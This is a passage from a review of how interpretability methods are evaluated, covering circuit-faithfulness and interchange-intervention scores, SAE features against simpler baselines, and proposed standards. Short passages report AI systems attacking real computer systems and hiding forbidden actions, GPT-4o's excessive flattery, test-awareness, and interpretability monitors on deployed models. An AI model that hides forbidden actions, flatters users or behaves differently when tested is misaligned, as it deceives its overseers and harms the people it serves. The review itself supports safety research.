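where *N* is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. The benchmark measures this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them, and calculates two scores. One is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which rewards circuits that perform well. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the model.

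The scores can disagree because a circuit that leaves out connections working against the right answer can have a faithfulness above 1. If faithfulness were 0.5 for circuits up to half the network's size and 1.5 for nearly all larger ones, the first score would be 1, the same as for circuits that match the model exactly, but the second would be 0.5, and its best possible value is 0.

The other track is closer to the question of monosemanticity. It tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that represents one variable in a proposed algorithm. For addition, the proposed algorithm carries a one when the last digits add up to ten or more. It carries a one in 17 + 25, which gives 42, but carries nothing in 30 + 47. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the zero from the second, the algorithm gives 32. If a method has found the carry in the network, swapping the corresponding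 features should make the network answer 32 too.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs for which the algorithm and the network give the same answer after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{F \leftarrow F(c)}(b)\big]$$

Here *b* is the original input, *c* is the second input, *H* is the algorithm with its variable *X*, and *N* is the network with the selected features *F*. The bracket equals 1 when the answers match and 0 otherwise.

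The multiple-choice questions test whether a method can separate two variables: the position of the correct answer and the letter that labels it. Suppose the correct answer is the fourth option, labelled D, in the original question and the second option, labelled Q, in a second question. Swapping in only the position from the second question should make the model answer B, the letter of the second option in the original question. Swapping in only the letter should make it answer Q. Features that mix position and letter cannot pass both tests.

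### How SAE features fared

Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to swap. The simplest replaces the whole vector. Three learn from examples which units to swap, choosing from the vector's own coordinates, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the features of publicly released SAEs. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions for the variable.

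SAE results are available for 16 combinations of model, task and variable, including some from RAVEL, the test of editing facts about cities. Simple averages over these 16 are:

| What the method swaps | Accuracy, average layer | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| directions learned by DAS | 71% | 80% |
| selected coordinates | 63% | 74% |
| selected principal components | 59% | 71% |
| selected SAE features | 57% | 69% |
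| the whole vector | 50% | 70% |

Averaged over layers, SAE features did worse than plain coordinates in 14 of the 16 cases, matched them in one, and beat them by one point in the other. They did somewhat better in their best layers, beating the coordinates four times. DAS has an advantage because it builds its directions from examples of the variable. That doesn't explain the gap between SAE features and coordinates, since both were selected using the same kind of examples.

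Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than "neurons", by which they mean any single coordinate of a vector. Most of their tests used the residual stream, the vector that carries information from one layer to the next. Its coordinates are not neurons in the sense of units that compute their own activation, so the result does not settle whether SAE features are better than such units.

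The benchmark also does not show that individual coordinates are monosemantic. A method may select any number of units, and a group of coordinates can together represent one variable even if each coordinate also helps represent other things. This mixture would affect the score only if it changed an answer in the test.

Failure can also be ambiguous. No method found the carry convincingly, with results at chance level for Gemma and only faint signs of success for Llama. The methods may have missed the variable, perhaps because the models do not represent it along straight directions, or the models may add numbers in some other way. The "known answer" in this track is a hypothesis about an ordinary network. The high scores of DAS are good evidence for the hypothesis for some of the multiple-choice variables, but there is no such evidence for the carry.

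### Networks with planted mechanisms

Training a network to use a known mechanism removes this doubt. InterpBench is a 2024 collection of transformers trained to carry out algorithms that the researchers chose. Mueller and colleagues used the same idea to train a network that finds the recipient in a sentence through known connections. They could then score each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it.

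The table compares these scores with results for the same task in GPT-2, which has no planted circuit. The GPT-2 score is the distance between the behaviour of the circuit a method finds and the behaviour of the whole model. Attribution patching quickly approximates the effect of replacing each connection's activation.

| Method | Planted network (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
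| random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| testing every connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| attribution patching, replacing activations with those from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| attribution patching, replacing activations with their average | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| attribution patching in several small steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact testing did best on GPT-2 but worse than random scores on the planted network. Replacing activations with their average worked slightly better than replacing them with activations from another input on the planted network, but much worse on GPT-2. The two columns use different measures, which may explain some of these differences. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that exact testing did poorly because it was too slow to run on many examples and because it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss their joint effects. A researcher who chose a method by its score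 on the planted network could have chosen badly for GPT-2.

Planted networks are therefore most useful for exposing failures. If a method cannot find a mechanism that is known to be there, its claims about other networks need separate support. A success shows that the method works on networks of that kind, and the algorithms planted so far are fairly simple. A planted circuit specifies which connections matter for a task, but its components could still respond to several concepts, so it cannot be used to check whether individual features are monosemantic. That requires planted concepts, as in the artificial activations used to test dictionaries, but those activations do not come from a working language model.

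### Comparing SAEs with simpler tools

We can score features on a practical task without knowing their correct interpretation. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests can count how many the detector catches and compare the result with a reasonable alternative, usually a probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. An accuracy of 90 percent for a classifier based on SAE features is unimpressive if a probe reaches 92 percent on the same data.

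Subhash Kantamneni and others tested SAE features as inputs for probes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* summarises their early results. SAEs showed promise when there were few training examples or the labels contained errors, and they could help to find mislabelled examples. But they often failed on data unlike the training data. The conditions where SAEs showed promise are realistic, because labels are often scarce, but an advantage there does not make SAEs better general-purpose detectors.

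Results for changing a model's behaviour have also been disappointing. Mueller and colleagues point out that their findings agree with those from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards chosen concepts, on which SAEs did poorly compared with simple methods. One exception is a 2024 case study on code generation, in which the company Tilde Research reported that steering with features related to regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) beat other methods.

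### Laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which developed the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, published negative results for SAEs on such practical tasks in 2025. That December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI, using experiments to measure its progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change a day later in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team planned to use proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models that resemble those researchers expect to face later and that have a clear test of success. One example that influenced him was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises when it is being tested.

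Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models' thinking at other levels of detail.

One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, while translating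 internal activity into text is working better. Monitors based on such tools already run on Anthropic's deployed models, but they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

These decisions are weak evidence about monosemanticity itself, because both teams were choosing how to spend limited time, and a laboratory with urgent safety problems could reasonably put off a project it still expected to succeed. They do show that two of the groups with the most experience with SAEs no longer make complete decomposition their main goal.

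### Whether usefulness measures monosemanticity

A feature can be useful without being monosemantic. The code-error feature described earlier covers several concepts but still works for steering a model. A feature that responds only to semicolons is monosemantic but may have no practical use. Most practical tests therefore measure something other than monosemanticity.

The two goals overlap when a task requires separating concepts. In the multiple-choice test, an intervention has to change the answer's position without changing its letter. If a researcher tries to remove a model's knowledge of one subject using a feature that mixes it with another, the model's knowledge of the other subject will be measurably damaged. Such tests detect only the mixtures that affect the task. A feature for position that also fired on Korean text would pass if all the questions were in English.

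Usefulness also needs a definition. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) respond to the objection that a method only needs to work in practice. They argue that somebody still has to define "steering well" and check that the chosen benchmark resembles real use.

The best remaining argument for monosemantic features is that they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. DAS, ordinary probes and most practical benchmarks need examples of the concept in advance. Because an SAE doesn't need them, a researcher could in principle browse its features and discover that a model tracks something unexpected. Comparing methods on known variables cannot test this. A fairer test would be to hide an unusual concept or behaviour in a model and measure how often people find it with and without the SAE.

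Other researchers have dropped the requirement of a single meaning. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that the neurons inside a transformer's layers are already sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. These are neurons in the usual sense, unlike the coordinates in most of the MIB tests. The team allows a neuron to have several modes, or distinct ways of being used, and studies how the rest of the network distinguishes them. Besides running the familiar detection and simulation tests, they check whether a description can be used to identify which mode is active. One neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. It is polysemantic by most of the definitions discussed earlier, but its description may still be accurate and useful.

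### Potts's defence of the field

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University rejects the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. He cites a 2013 study that visualised what an image classifier had learned and used the findings to build a better one. The later discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue repeated sequences, led to better versions of a rival architecture. Research on how transformers represent word order helped models handle much longer texts.

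These are real successes, but they don't depend on finding units with one meaning. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. By that definition, interpretability has contributed to nearly every advance in AI, which makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about any particular method.

Potts concedes that the record on safety is weaker and says he has no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed the problem by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit or feature. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now and invest in interpretability for the longer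 term.

Anthropic's monitors and investigations weaken that concession somewhat, because interpretability is now part of everyday safety work. But they do not yet show how many problems these tools catch that other methods would have missed.

### Proposals for common standards

Practical tests do not remove the need for shared rules, since each team can still choose the task on which its method looks best. Three publications from 2026 propose different remedies:

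| Proposal | What it would help to settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| five-part framework (Barez and colleagues) | which method does better on which criterion | how to weigh the criteria |
| continuous review (Lan and colleagues) | whether a published claim has survived later checks | what counts as a good result |
| three scientific standards (*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*) | whether a claim is strong enough to act on | which measurements and thresholds to use |

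The proposals are less independent than they look, because Fazl Barez is an author of all three.

Barez and colleagues want every method tested on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness measures whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of changing it. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Stability measures whether the findings hold under a new random seed, a slightly different setting or a paraphrased input. Causal validity measures whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether they affect other behaviours. Human interpretability measures whether the explanation helps people, for example by making their predictions about the model more accurate.

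None of the five is monosemanticity. The closest is a measure within causal validity that the survey calls specificity, although it concerns effects and not the inputs on which a feature fires:

$$\mathrm{Specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

Here *s*(*S*, *B*) is the average effect on the behaviour *B* of changing the components *S*, and the sum covers *B* and a set of control behaviours. If switching off a feature lowers performance by 8 points on the target and by 1 point on each of two controls, its specificity is 8/10, or 0.8. With ten such controls, the same feature would score 8/18, or 0.44. Researchers would therefore have to agree on the controls before comparing scores. A second meaning of the feature would not lower the score if none of the controls involved it.

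Under the framework, researchers should also compare their method with baselines such as random directions and individual neurons, and report failures. Barez and colleagues warn that testing all five dimensions may require too many resources for large studies and that any pass mark will be partly arbitrary.

Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how the same kind of small network performs a mathematical operation. A third paper later found that each was partly right and that their methods had made the results impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time. Software would trace which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, so that refuting an assumption would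 cast doubt on every claim that relies on it.

Recurring lessons would become guidelines that the community could revise. For SAE features, Lan and colleagues suggest checking how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, and testing whether absorption is the cause. They respond to the objection that standards could stifle new ideas by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and that passing them should not count as proof of quality. Such a platform would be well suited to problems that affect many results at once, such as the marking flaw in fuzzing tests. It would need enough people willing to do checks that bring little prestige.

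Under the third proposal, individual claims should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove them wrong; reproducible, meaning that they hold across repeated runs and changed conditions; and predictive, meaning that they specify what the model will do in cases nobody has yet examined. SAE features can fall short when steering with a feature works on some inputs but fails on similar ones, or when several different features appear to cause the same behaviour. In one study, a refusal feature that researchers found in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. These standards would rule out many vague claims that a feature "represents" something, but would not give laboratories a common way to measure monosemanticity.

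None of the three has become a common standard. Barez and colleagues published their framework only in November 2026 and call it a starting point. Lan and colleagues say their platform does not yet have the users it would need. Shared benchmarks are further along, since SAEBench is in regular use and MIB has working leaderboards, but neither produces a score for monosemanticity.
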